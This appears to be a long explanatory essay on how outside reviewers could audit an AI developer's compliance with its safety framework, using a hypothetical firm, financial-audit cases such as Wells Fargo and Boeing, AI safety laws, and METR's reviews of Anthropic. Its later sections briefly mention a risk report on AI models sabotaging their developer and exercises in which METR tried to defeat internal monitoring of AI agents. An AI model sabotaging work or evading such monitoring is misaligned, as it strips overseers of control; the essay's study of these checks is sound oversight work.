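The policy review adds three percentage points when used alone but only one when used after the process test. Based on these numbers, a reviewer who can run only one test should choose the process test.

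Passing a policy review means little, but failing one would be informative. Only 350 compliant companies fail, compared with 600 non-compliant ones, so a failure reduces the chance that a company is compliant from 70% to about 37%. The review is therefore a cheap way to find some of the worst cases.

The last row of the table assumes that a non-compliant company that passes the policy review is no more likely than other non-compliant companies to pass the process test. People often assume this kind of independence when they combine evidence about safety. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* compares using two lines of argument with running two versions of a program, where the pair might be expected to be more reliable than either version. The benefit shrinks if both versions contain the same fault. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025)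 notes that multiplying probabilities, a common way to combine confidence in separate claims, also assumes that the claims are independent.

### When leaders can spoil the records

Weak leadership could undermine a process test. Suppose that in 40% of the non-compliant companies, managers let staff backdate test results and approvals. These companies pass the process test 90% of the time, while the other non-compliant companies still pass 15% of the time. Overall, the pass rate among non-compliant companies rises from 15% to 45%. Judged on the process test alone, a company that passes then has only about an 82% chance of being compliant.

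Adding the policy review would raise this to only 85%, because a company can have a well-written framework and still backdate records. The reviewer needs a high-level test that targets backdating, such as private interviews about pressure to alter records and a check of how managers treated people who refused. Suppose this leadership check is passed by 90% of compliant companies, 90% of non-compliant companies that don't backdate, and 20% of non-compliant companies that do. Assume also that the results of different tests are independent within each group.

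| Tests passed, with some companies backdating | Compliant companies | Non-compliant companies | Chance that a company in this group complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process test | 6,300 | 1,350 | 82% |
| Process test and policy review | 5,985 | 1,080 | 85% |
| Leadership check | 6,300 | 1,860 | 77% |
| Process test and leadership check | 5,670 | 459 | 93% |

Alone, the leadership check raises the chance of compliance only from 70% to 77%. It raises the chance more after a process test, from 82% to 93%, because it is good at finding the companies whose records are false.

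So reviewers need evidence from both levels. A reviewer who has tested only high-level controls also needs process tests, because many companies with good policies don't follow them. Testing only processes isn't enough either, because the reviewer needs to know whether the people at the top would let staff falsify the evidence. The PCAOB recognises this dependence by including how far a control relies on others, such as the control environment, in its list of factors that affect the control's risk.

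A reviewer who prefers to test only processes could reasonably propose using better records. If the release system sets the dates automatically and nobody at Larkfield can edit them, backdating won't work. The pass rate for non-compliant companies should return to about 15%, and the process test alone would again give about 93%. This may be cheaper and more reliable than interviewing people about their managers. But even a secure log can't show whether the head of safety felt free to refuse, so the reviewer would still need some evidence about leadership for that part of commitment B.

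These pass rates are invented, and different ones could make either test more valuable. The most important number is usually the share of non-compliant companies that would pass, which a reviewer can estimate only by asking how a company could cheat. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out that how much certainty is enough is a separate question. A 7% chance of being wrong might be acceptable for a minor product but far too high for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

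### How long findings last

A US auditor's opinion on financial controls applies to a single date, the end of the company's fiscal year. Testing a control over a longer period provides more evidence, as does testing it closer to that date, and the auditor has to balance the two. If a company replaces a bad control and the new one has worked for long enough to test, the auditor may not need to test the old one for this opinion.

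That rule would be wrong for commitment B, which applies to every release. Suppose Larkfield puts an automatic block on its research servers in October. By December it may have an effective control over internal use, but it still broke its promise over Heron in March. The reviewer should report both facts because readers will use them for different purposes. A customer deciding whether to trust Larkfield next year will care more about the new block, while someone asking whether Larkfield kept its word will care more about the broken promise.

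A review that covers a period also needs evidence up to the end of that period. Auditors often test controls some months before the year ends and then update the results, which they call rolling forward. PCAOB inspectors found firms that had tested highly subjective controls three to six months before year-end and then made only general inquiries about whether anything had changed. The PCAOB staff say inquiry may be enough if the control is low-risk, earlier tests found no problems, little time has passed and nothing significant has changed. Larkfield's release gate would not meet those conditions, so if the reviewer finished testing in September and the report covers the year to December, the reviewer should check every release in between.

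The PCAOB also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. If Larkfield's staff knew that the reviewer always examined customer launches in September, they might be more careful about those launches than about internal use in March.

At AI developers, findings can become outdated much faster than a yearly cycle allows. Homewood and colleagues suggest reviews every 12 months for companies that want to do more than the minimum. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as companies change their models and the software around them. They propose different schedules for different subjects:

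- Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and release gates in depth once or twice a year.
- A new release, a training run or a serious incident could trigger its own review.
- Automated monitoring would cover things that change constantly, such as system settings and how a model behaves for customers.

This schedule suggests that findings about high-level controls usually stay current longer, but there are exceptions. A new chief executive could change the pressure on safety staff within weeks, while a release gate might run unchanged for a year. The reviewer should therefore ask what would make each finding out of date, whatever the level of the control.

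Brundage and colleagues want every certification to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower grade when those conditions change materially. Larkfield's reviewer could write that the release block worked from January to December, and that this finding lapses if Larkfield replaces the release system or changes who can override it. Model changes are harder, because experts haven't agreed on how large a gain in capability should trigger a new review. Until they do, the reviewer has to choose a limit and state it in the report.

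## What to conclude when the two levels disagree

A reviewer may find a clear policy and a committed board, but also records showing that staff skipped the procedure. Or a company may have perfect records but leaders who punish people for objecting. Averaging the results into a middling grade would mislead readers either way, because it would hide which part of the commitment had failed.

### Sound policies, failing procedures

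The US bank Wells Fargo had a code of ethics, ethics training and an anonymous reporting channel. Its retail division set up a task force on dishonest selling in 2002. Even so, consultants identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that customers may not have authorised.

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), from the bank's independent directors, blames the way the retail division set and enforced sales targets. The division's leaders often expected only half their regions to meet the plan. They ranked branches and staff against the plan and linked pay and promotion to the results. Wells Fargo trained its bankers not to cheat, but many believed they would lose their jobs if they missed their targets.

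| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations of sales misconduct per quarter | 288 (second quarter of 2007) | 1,469 (fourth quarter of 2013) |
| Resulting dismissals and resignations per quarter | 61 (second quarter of 2007) | 447 (fourth quarter of 2013) |
| New accounts into which customers put money | About 90% (2005) | Below 80% (2012) |

The bank had more employees by 2013, and better detection may explain some of the increase in allegations. But neither would explain why customers left more of their new accounts empty.

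EthicsLine did receive reports. In July 2012 the head of corporate security warned colleagues that both reports and confirmed fraud were increasing. The directors' lawyers had found no pattern of retaliation against people who complained, although they had not finished looking. The real failure was that the bank usually dismissed the employee and left the sales targets in place, which a test message would not have revealed. An internal investigator had recommended in August 2004 that the bank consider reducing or eliminating sales goals, but it did not eliminate them until October 2016.

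One of the bank's audits shows how a document review can miss this kind of problem. In 2012 internal auditors examined whether branch pay plans might encourage misconduct. They relied mainly on the plan documents and didn't interview any bankers. They concluded that the plans' measures of customer service and sales quality adequately balanced the emphasis on sales.

Boeing is a more recent example, with broader evidence. After two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX, Congress ordered a review of the company's safety management by an expert panel. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, published the panel's findings in February 2024 as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. Over about a year, the panel received more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed over 100 policies and procedures, studied seven surveys by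 Boeing and two unions, and held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA staff.

In 2020 the FAA had accepted the safety management system at Boeing's commercial aircraft business as meeting the intent of its standards. The panel agreed that the written procedures followed the international and FAA frameworks. It found large gaps between those procedures and what employees understood or did:

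| Written system | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| A company-wide safety management system | Many employees could not show that they knew its purpose or procedures |
| Speak Up, a preferred channel for reporting concerns | Employees doubted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers, who did not consistently enter the reports in the system |
| Compulsory safety training | Boeing counted how many people completed it, but did not measure their competence |
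| New reporting lines to protect engineers who approve designs on the FAA's behalf | Some of these engineers still reported to their old supervisors, and written procedures still described the old structure |

The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The FAA accepted all 53, including those addressed to itself, in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The FAA's acceptance of Boeing's system in 2020 was some evidence that the system was properly designed, but a customer could not safely infer from it that people throughout the company were using the system.

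The panel mostly reported its results as "many" or "a majority" of employees, so readers can't calculate how common each problem was. Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them, which may have made them more guarded. Serious quality problems with Boeing products became public while the panel was working, but it did not investigate particular accidents and could not say whether the gaps it found had caused any.

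People can also work safely without knowing a safety system well. A mechanic might follow every required step without knowing their official names, and some Boeing employees could describe daily activities that fitted the safety programme. Larkfield's reviewer should therefore ask an engineer to demonstrate what happens before a launch rather than define "release gate".

When a policy is sound but the procedure fails, the reviewer should use the process evidence to judge whether the company kept its promise. The policy still has some value, because staff can cite it when they complain and the company can return to it. The reviewer then has to find out whether the failure was an isolated mistake or, as at Wells Fargo, a predictable result of how the company rewarded people.

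### Sound procedures, weak leadership

Senior managers can also defeat procedures that work well for everyone else, by bypassing them or pressuring subordinates to do so. Auditors call this management override.

The PCAOB considers controls over management override important at all companies and tells auditors to evaluate whether a company has enough of them. They include checks on unusual transactions, late accounting entries, dealings with related parties and major estimates, as well as measures to reduce the pressure on managers to falsify results. At Larkfield, a reviewer could look for similar warning signs:

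- executives who can override the release block
- test plans that someone changed after seeing early results
- launches that managers hurried through before a fundraising deadline
- bonuses that depend on launch dates

Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, is an extreme example of the risk. Its board approved a waiver of the code of ethics for the chief financial officer, so a reviewer who checked only for board approval would have found it. The more important question was why the board would exempt the person in charge of the accounts from the company's own rules.

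Some of Wells Fargo's procedures worked as intended. In December 2013 its internal auditors rated the retail division's process for detecting sales misconduct "Effective", in the same quarter that allegations of misconduct peaked. The auditors were comfortable with their rating because the bank was identifying violations, investigating them and dismissing the people responsible. They also rated the division's culture "Strong" for 2013 and 2014, partly because of its controls and the standing of its risk managers.

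The auditors had tested the process against too narrow an objective. It may have been good at catching employees who broke the rules, but the bank also needed targets that didn't encourage rule-breaking. Brundage and colleagues call a similar mistake in AI auditing an "abstraction error", in which a reviewer examines one part of a company in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole.

Wells Fargo's chief executive, John Stumpf, also misread the evidence. He learned in 2013 that the retail division was dismissing about 1% of its employees each year for sales violations, and he took this as proof that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the 1% included only those the bank had caught, and the total over several years would be much higher.

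The board received less information than it asked for. In May 2015 its risk committee requested the total number of dismissals for sales misconduct. Managers told the committee about 230 people who had lost their jobs after one investigation. The bank's investigators had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations across the retail division in 2013 and another 1,293 in 2014. A draft of the presentation had included the 1% figure, but someone removed it during a conference call. None of the participants the directors' lawyers interviewed could remember why.

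A reviewer who saw only the board's minutes would have found directors asking good questions about a problem that managers said was under control. The reviewer could have found the discrepancy only by comparing the presentation with the investigators' database. Larkfield's reviewer should likewise check at least some of the numbers in board papers against the original records.

The account of what the board knew calls for care because it comes from the board itself. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls the investigation only nominally independent. The directors published their report two weeks before a shareholder meeting, and an influential adviser to shareholders had recommended voting against all four directors who oversaw the investigation. They had an interest in blaming managers. The figures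 from the bank's databases are more reliable than the directors' judgement of their own conduct, although the bank supplied those too.

Good procedures under weak leaders can still support a limited conclusion. A release log that Larkfield's leaders can't alter would be good evidence about past launches, but they could change the procedure next year.

### Evidence beyond the scandals

The Wells Fargo, Boeing and Enron cases are well known because something went badly wrong. They show that good documents can coexist with serious failures, but not how often a review of policies alone would mislead.

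Studying only scandals can make good policies look like a sham. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies have good policies, and 3% of companies have a scandal, whatever their policies. Then 27 of the 30 scandals would be at companies with good policies, but another 873 companies with good policies would have had no scandal. Some of those 873 might still be breaking their promises unnoticed, so a lack of scandals doesn't prove that companies follow their policies.

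Researchers have studied larger groups of companies using the control weaknesses that companies must disclose. The most serious kind is a material weakness, which means there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will fail to prevent or catch a material error in its accounts in time. Some material weaknesses affect a single account, such as stock or tax, and others affect controls across the whole company.

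Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007), in *Accruals quality and internal control over financial reporting*, examined 705 companies that disclosed at least one material weakness between August 2002 and November 2005. They measured the quality of each company's accruals, which are amounts it records before cash changes hands, such as revenue from a sale on credit. If customers later pay roughly what the company recorded, its estimate was good.

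Companies with material weaknesses generally had poorer estimates, but company-level weaknesses accounted for this relationship. The researchers found no such link for weaknesses in specific accounts. One possible explanation is that auditors can work around a faulty control over one account by checking more of its figures directly, which they can't easily do when the problem affects the whole company.

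Rahmat's master's thesis on 241 US companies that disclosed material weaknesses between 2009 and 2013 also found that company-level weaknesses drove the link with poor accruals. A thesis on a smaller sample is modest support, but its data come from after the PCAOB changed its rules in 2007.

Fraud shows a similar pattern. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017) found in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* that companies with material weaknesses were more likely to have fraud by top managers revealed later. This higher risk was associated with entity-wide weaknesses but not with process-level ones. The researchers think that weak controls at the top give managers more opportunity to commit fraud.

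Most weak controls probably lead to honest mistakes. *The effect of SOX internal control deficiencies and their remediation on accrual quality* (2008) reports that companies with control deficiencies had unusually large accruals, some raising profits and others lowering them. Managers trying to inflate profits would probably push the figures mostly one way. This is compatible with the fraud study, since fraud is rare and could still be more common at companies with weak controls at the top.

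None of these studies proves that company-level weaknesses caused the bad accounts. Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007) studied 779 companies in *Determinants of weaknesses in internal control over financial reporting* and found that those with entity-wide problems tended to be smaller, younger and financially weaker. Such companies might produce poor estimates whatever their controls. The researchers allowed for known differences in their study of accruals, but they could not measure everything that makes a company badly run.

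These results support taking a weakness at the top seriously even when individual procedures look sound, but they don't mean that an AI developer can tolerate faulty procedures. A financial auditor who finds a bad control over inventory can count the inventory and have the company correct its accounts before it publishes them. But if Larkfield's release gate lets an untested model through, there may be no other chance to catch it before customers start using it.

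*Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control* uses the quality of companies' later unaudited accounts as an indirect measure of their controls. Research using this approach linked control audits with better quarterly accounts through 2006. After the PCAOB's new standard in 2007, companies disclosed fewer material weaknesses while the quality of their quarterly accounts fell. Auditors may have been missing weaknesses they would previously have found. But the financial crisis began at about the same time, and the new standard changed much more than the rule on high-level controls.

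To answer the question directly, a study could start with a random sample of companies. Reviewers would judge each company from its policies, and a separate team would test its procedures without knowing the first result. The share of companies that passed the policy review but failed the process test would show how often the policy review misleads. The studies above can't supply that figure because they compare kinds of disclosed weakness.

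### How auditors grade a deficiency

Financial auditors judge how serious a fault in a company's controls is by how likely the controls are to fail to prevent or catch an error and how large that error could be (AS 2201, paragraphs .62 to .70). They don't have to express the likelihood as a percentage. A company with even one material weakness cannot call its controls effective.

Under paragraph .64, severity doesn't depend on whether an error has occurred. An unlocked safe is a serious deficiency even if nobody has stolen from it. But the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working perfectly, so one deviation does not automatically make it ineffective.

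Auditors then consider how deficiencies interact, because several minor ones that affect the same account may add up to a material weakness. At Larkfield, the limit on internal access is applied by hand, and the search for unregistered models happens only once a month. Together, these deficiencies could amount to a material weakness by letting hundreds of employees use an untested model for weeks.

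A compensating control can make a deficiency less severe by limiting the harm when another control fails. Under paragraph .68, it has to be precise enough to prevent or catch an error that could be material, so a general commitment to safety would not qualify.

Paragraph .69 lists warning signs of a material weakness, including any fraud by senior managers, however small, and ineffective oversight by the board's audit committee. Auditors also consider whether the controls provide enough assurance to satisfy prudent officials managing their own affairs.

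A reviewer could adapt these questions to an AI developer:

| Question in a financial audit | Question at Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Could the controls miss an error? | Could a model reach users without valid tests and a genuine approval? |
| How large could the error be? | How dangerous could the model be, and how many people could use it before someone withdrew it? |
| Do other deficiencies affect the same account? | Do other faults make the same kind of release possible? |
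| Would a compensating control catch a material error? | Would another control stop the model before it could do serious harm? |
| Does the audit committee oversee reporting effectively? | Does the board learn about safety failures and act on them? |

Materiality is the hardest part to adapt. Auditors can compare an error with a company's profits, but there is no agreed figure for how much risk from an AI model is material. Larkfield's reviewer could use the company's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities as a starting point, and say in the findings that Larkfield chose them.

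### One missed approval at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield's only fault had been one late approval among 12 releases. Its policy is clear, the board follows safety closely, and staff say privately that they feel free to object. But the Plover model reached customers on a Friday, and the head of safety did not approve it until Monday. Testers had finished all the planned tests before the launch and found nothing alarming.

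Larkfield broke commitment B, despite the 11 correct releases. The reviewer should report the breach and then grade the deficiency separately, which requires finding out why it happened.

In one possible case, Larkfield had changed its staff permissions that week and the release system mistakenly accepted a deputy's signature. The deputy was qualified and had read the full test report. The system would still have blocked a model with missing tests, and Larkfield corrected the permissions on Monday. This is a deficiency, but the chance of a dangerous model getting through was small, so the reviewer could reasonably grade it below a material weakness.

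The grade would be different if an engineer had launched Plover through an emergency route meant for urgent security fixes. Suppose six engineers can use this route, which bypasses the release block. Plover had passed its tests, but the next model released this way might not have been tested at all. Because this creates a reasonable possibility of a release that could do severe harm, the reviewer should treat the open route as the equivalent of a material weakness, even though Plover caused no harm.

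Larkfield might argue that other controls make up for the open route. Its board reviews a list of launches every quarter, which is far too late. A much better control would be an automatic monitor that checks all live models every ten minutes and withdraws any without an approved report. The reviewer could test it with a harmless dummy model and confirm that the six engineers can't switch it off. If the monitor works, it could lower the grade for models that run on Larkfield's own servers. It would be little help if Larkfield published a model's weights, because people could keep the copies they had downloaded.

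Larkfield's good policy can't stop a launch, so it does not compensate for the open route. The policy may explain why the engineer reported the mistake and why managers did not hide it, which gives the reviewer some reason to expect a prompt repair.

### Twelve good records under weak leaders

Now suppose the reverse. All 12 releases have finished tests and timely approvals, and nobody can edit the release log. But in private interviews, the head of safety says that the chief executive threatened to replace them if they delayed another launch. Two testers separately say that managers made them leave a difficult test out of a plan while it was still a draft. The board's safety committee has met once in two years, and the only document it saw was a one-page summary from the head of product.

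Larkfield met the literal wording of commitment B. Staff completed every test in the plan, and the company approved the results before each release. The reviewer should say so, because the records support it and reporting a breach would be unfair.

The approval control is still ineffective, because a head of safety who expects to be fired for saying no lacks the necessary authority in practice. The testers' account also raises doubts about the process's design, because managers can weaken a test plan before the release system enforces it.

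This deficiency could affect every release, including the release of a dangerous model. The board's poor oversight is another warning sign, since the head of safety has nobody to appeal to. Unless Larkfield has a strong compensating control, the reviewer should grade the deficiency as the equivalent of a material weakness.

The release block would not compensate, because it checks only that an approval exists. An outside evaluator might compensate if they could choose the tests, see the results before launch and stop a release without the chief executive's consent. An evaluator who could only send a report to this board would be much less useful.

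The reviewer should report both that Larkfield followed the required steps for all 12 releases and that its leaders had made the approvals unreliable as a safeguard. Larkfield could close an emergency release route in a day, and the reviewer could check the repair almost immediately. A repair to the head of safety's authority would take longer to verify. New reporting lines and a more active board would help, but the best evidence would be what happened the next time the head of safety wanted to delay a launch.

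## What laws require and outside reviewers test at AI developers

Larkfield's reviewer could choose which release to trace, read the access logs and question the head of safety in private. No law in force in December 2026 routinely gives an outside auditor that much access to a real AI developer. California and the European Union hold large developers to written safety frameworks, and New York will do so from January 2027. But all three let developers decide whether to hire anyone to check that their staff follow those frameworks.

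### Three legal regimes

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. *SB 53* requires them to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, uses third parties, and makes sure staff carry out the framework.

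The same developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. The law firm Skadden's briefing *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) advises developers to prepare not only a framework but also procedures for identifying and reporting such incidents. The duty to report is of little use without a process for detecting incidents, because a company can't report one that nobody has noticed.

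SB 53 sets few safety standards of its own. Each company writes its own commitments, and the state can punish it for breaking them or for making materially false statements about keeping them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* puts the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a company's framework, but adds that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The risk of a fine gives developers a reason to keep discretionary phrases such as "may consider" in their frameworks.

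An earlier draft of SB 53 required independent third parties to audit developers every year for compliance with the safety guidelines, according to LegiPlex, a legislation tracker. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. California's Attorney General can still sue over a breach, but has to learn about it first, perhaps from a whistleblower, an incident report or somebody who has read the company's documents closely.

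New York's RAISE Act, as amended after the governor signed it, closely follows SB 53. Both require large developers to publish frameworks, but the RAISE Act gives developers less time to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, the risks of very large-scale harm from those models. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which commits them to write a safety framework and a report on each model for the European Commission's AI Office. The public may see only summaries of these documents.

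| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main documents | Public framework, public report on each new model | Public framework | Framework and model reports for the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
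| Who can enforce it | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new oversight office | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The difference in fines is large. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the European maximum would be €300 million.

Commitment 8 is the part of the Code most closely related to audit. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance about it. The person responsible for assurance, who might be the head of internal audit, must tell the board or a similar body whether the company's risk processes are adequate. Under the Code, an internal audit team or equivalent should support this person, with outside assurance where appropriate.

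This is a high-level control. A reviewer could confirm from an organisation chart that somebody holds the job, but to find out whether that person does it properly, the reviewer would have to read their reports to the board and repeat some of the checks behind them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of twelve companies a score of 0% for involving internal auditors.

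The Code also asks signatories to assess their own frameworks at least once a year. They have to consider whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, including any instances in which they didn't. Each company therefore does its own adequacy review and compliance review. The Code also provides for independent outsiders to evaluate models, with some exceptions, but testing a model's capabilities doesn't check whether the company followed its own rules.

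Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers could let it examine a company as closely as Larkfield's reviewer did. But the Commission doesn't have to use them on any fixed schedule, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. That exemption may cover some internal use, the kind of use in which Larkfield broke its promise over Heron. SB 53, by contrast, explicitly covers risks from internal use.

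Congress had passed no equivalent law by early December 2026. One proposal, a draft from Anthropic, would have overridden a good deal of state law, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### Kinds of outside review

The law doesn't require outside compliance reviews, so what reviewers test depends mostly on what developers publish or agree to show them. Some existing kinds of review would have been much more likely than others to catch the Heron breach at Larkfield, where 240 staff were using the model nine days before it was approved.

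| Kind of review | What the reviewer examines | Would it catch the early internal use of Heron? |
|---|---|---|
| Public rating | Published documents, sometimes with a company survey | No, unless Larkfield disclosed it |
| ISO 42001 certification | The company's system for managing AI | Perhaps, if auditors sampled that release |
| SOC 2 report | Named controls over security and customer data | Only if the 50-person limit were one of those controls |
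| Review of a risk report | The company's argument that risk is low | Only if the report mentioned it |
| Review with internal access | Records and staff relevant to a chosen question | Yes, if the question covered internal releases |
| Third-party compliance review | Whether staff followed the framework | Yes, if the reviewer saw the access logs |

### Ratings from public documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed rating of the frameworks themselves. Staff at the nonprofit SaferAI drew 65 weighted criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored twelve companies on each. They published all 780 scores, each with the supporting text from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

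Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was poor in all four areas:

| Area | Median score | Score if a company adopted every best practice of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The study acknowledges that the scores are low partly because of the standard it chose, since AI risk management is much younger than aviation safety. The governance gap is harder to excuse. The median score for having a senior risk officer was 0%, and a company doesn't need new science to appoint one.

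A rating like this can show that a company has promised too little or weakened a promise. The study found revisions that made commitments less specific or less strong without a clear justification. But the rating can't show whether a company keeps its promises, which the study lists among its limitations. The study also says that it assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. A company could therefore improve its score by adding a few paragraphs to a document, or lose marks for a procedure its staff follow every day but have never published. The scores also become outdated quickly. Anthropic has replaced the policy that earned the 34%.

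The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes an edition with 33 indicators in six areas, and many of the indicators cover topics outside the frameworks. This breadth helps readers compare whole companies, and the Institute's survey adds some facts that companies hadn't published. But nobody checks the survey answers against internal records, so the index still depends on what companies choose to say about themselves.

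### Certifications

ISO 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system. To award a certificate, an outside auditor checks that the company has policies and objectives for its AI work, assesses risks, runs internal audits and corrects the faults it finds. The auditor may well look at records too. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. But the standard doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous to release, and the certificate covers only the activities within its stated scope.

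A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's assessment of a company's controls over its systems and its customers' data. It always covers security, and the company can add subjects such as confidentiality or availability. In a Type 1 report, the accountants assess the design of the controls on a single date, and in a Type 2 report they also test whether the controls operated effectively over a period, usually several months.

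A Type 2 report is a thorough process-level test that uses samples and lists deviations. Its method is close to what commitment B needs, but its subject is usually quite different. Larkfield could have an excellent report on who can open customers' files while hundreds of its staff were using an untested model. Before relying on either kind of certificate, a reader should check the scope and the list of controls. Most of the public can't do this for SOC 2 reports, which normally go only to customers and others who agree to keep them confidential.

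In principle, an accounting firm could use the same method to report on a safety framework. Larkfield would have to list its release gate and 50-person limit among the controls and describe them precisely enough to test.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The evaluation organisation METR has examined unpublished evidence at several developers and is partly independent of them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, although AI companies give it access to models and the means to run them.

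Most of METR's published reviews concern Anthropic, and the first ones tested Anthropic's arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that two of its Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR received the redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, along with other material. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assurances, so part of the review relied on Anthropic's own statements.

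In a second review, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, and later a revised one. It promised to update its opinion if the public text changed in ways that affected its views. This sensibly guards against a company quietly editing a document after a reviewer approves it.

METR has also rejected Anthropic's reasoning about the danger of AI speeding up AI research, which appeared in a section of Anthropic's first full Risk Report in February 2026. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section had not adequately shown that the risk was low, though it might have been. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the way Anthropic had framed and divided the questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such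 questions badly.

Access varied widely between reviews, even within a few weeks. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

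According to its contents list, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes many process-level controls, including a review before models enter internal use, automated monitoring of how staff use them, and filters that block some actions. A reviewer with only the report can judge whether these controls would be enough if they worked as described. To check whether they do, somebody has to inspect the monitoring system or attack it. METR's website lists exercises at both OpenAI and Anthropic in which it tried to defeat their internal monitoring of AI agents. Those exercises test one important control directly, much as Larkfield's reviewer did by submitting a dummy model to the release system.

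METR had much more internal access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any increase was due to AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements between 12 August and 29 October, and talked to the researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

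Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main statistical analysis gave 1.9, but reasonable changes to its assumptions produced anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

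Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That's a reasonable concern, but it shows a limit of this kind of review, since readers have to decide how far to trust the conclusion of someone who has seen the evidence. Brinsa reports METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

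### Comparing a public report with a private one

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Here METR could compare Anthropic's public and private statements, which no public rating can do. According to Brinsa, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI in its public report as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied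 a factor of 1.97.

Neither version was strictly false, since 1.97 is below 2. But a member of the public would have thought Anthropic was well below 2, and KSL quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review. She wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, in a comment thezvi quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

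A reviewer of this threshold also has to check which version of its wording applies to the models under review. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes since the previous report. A reviewer who applied the old wording to the July models, or the new wording to the February models, could reach a wrong answer even with good data.

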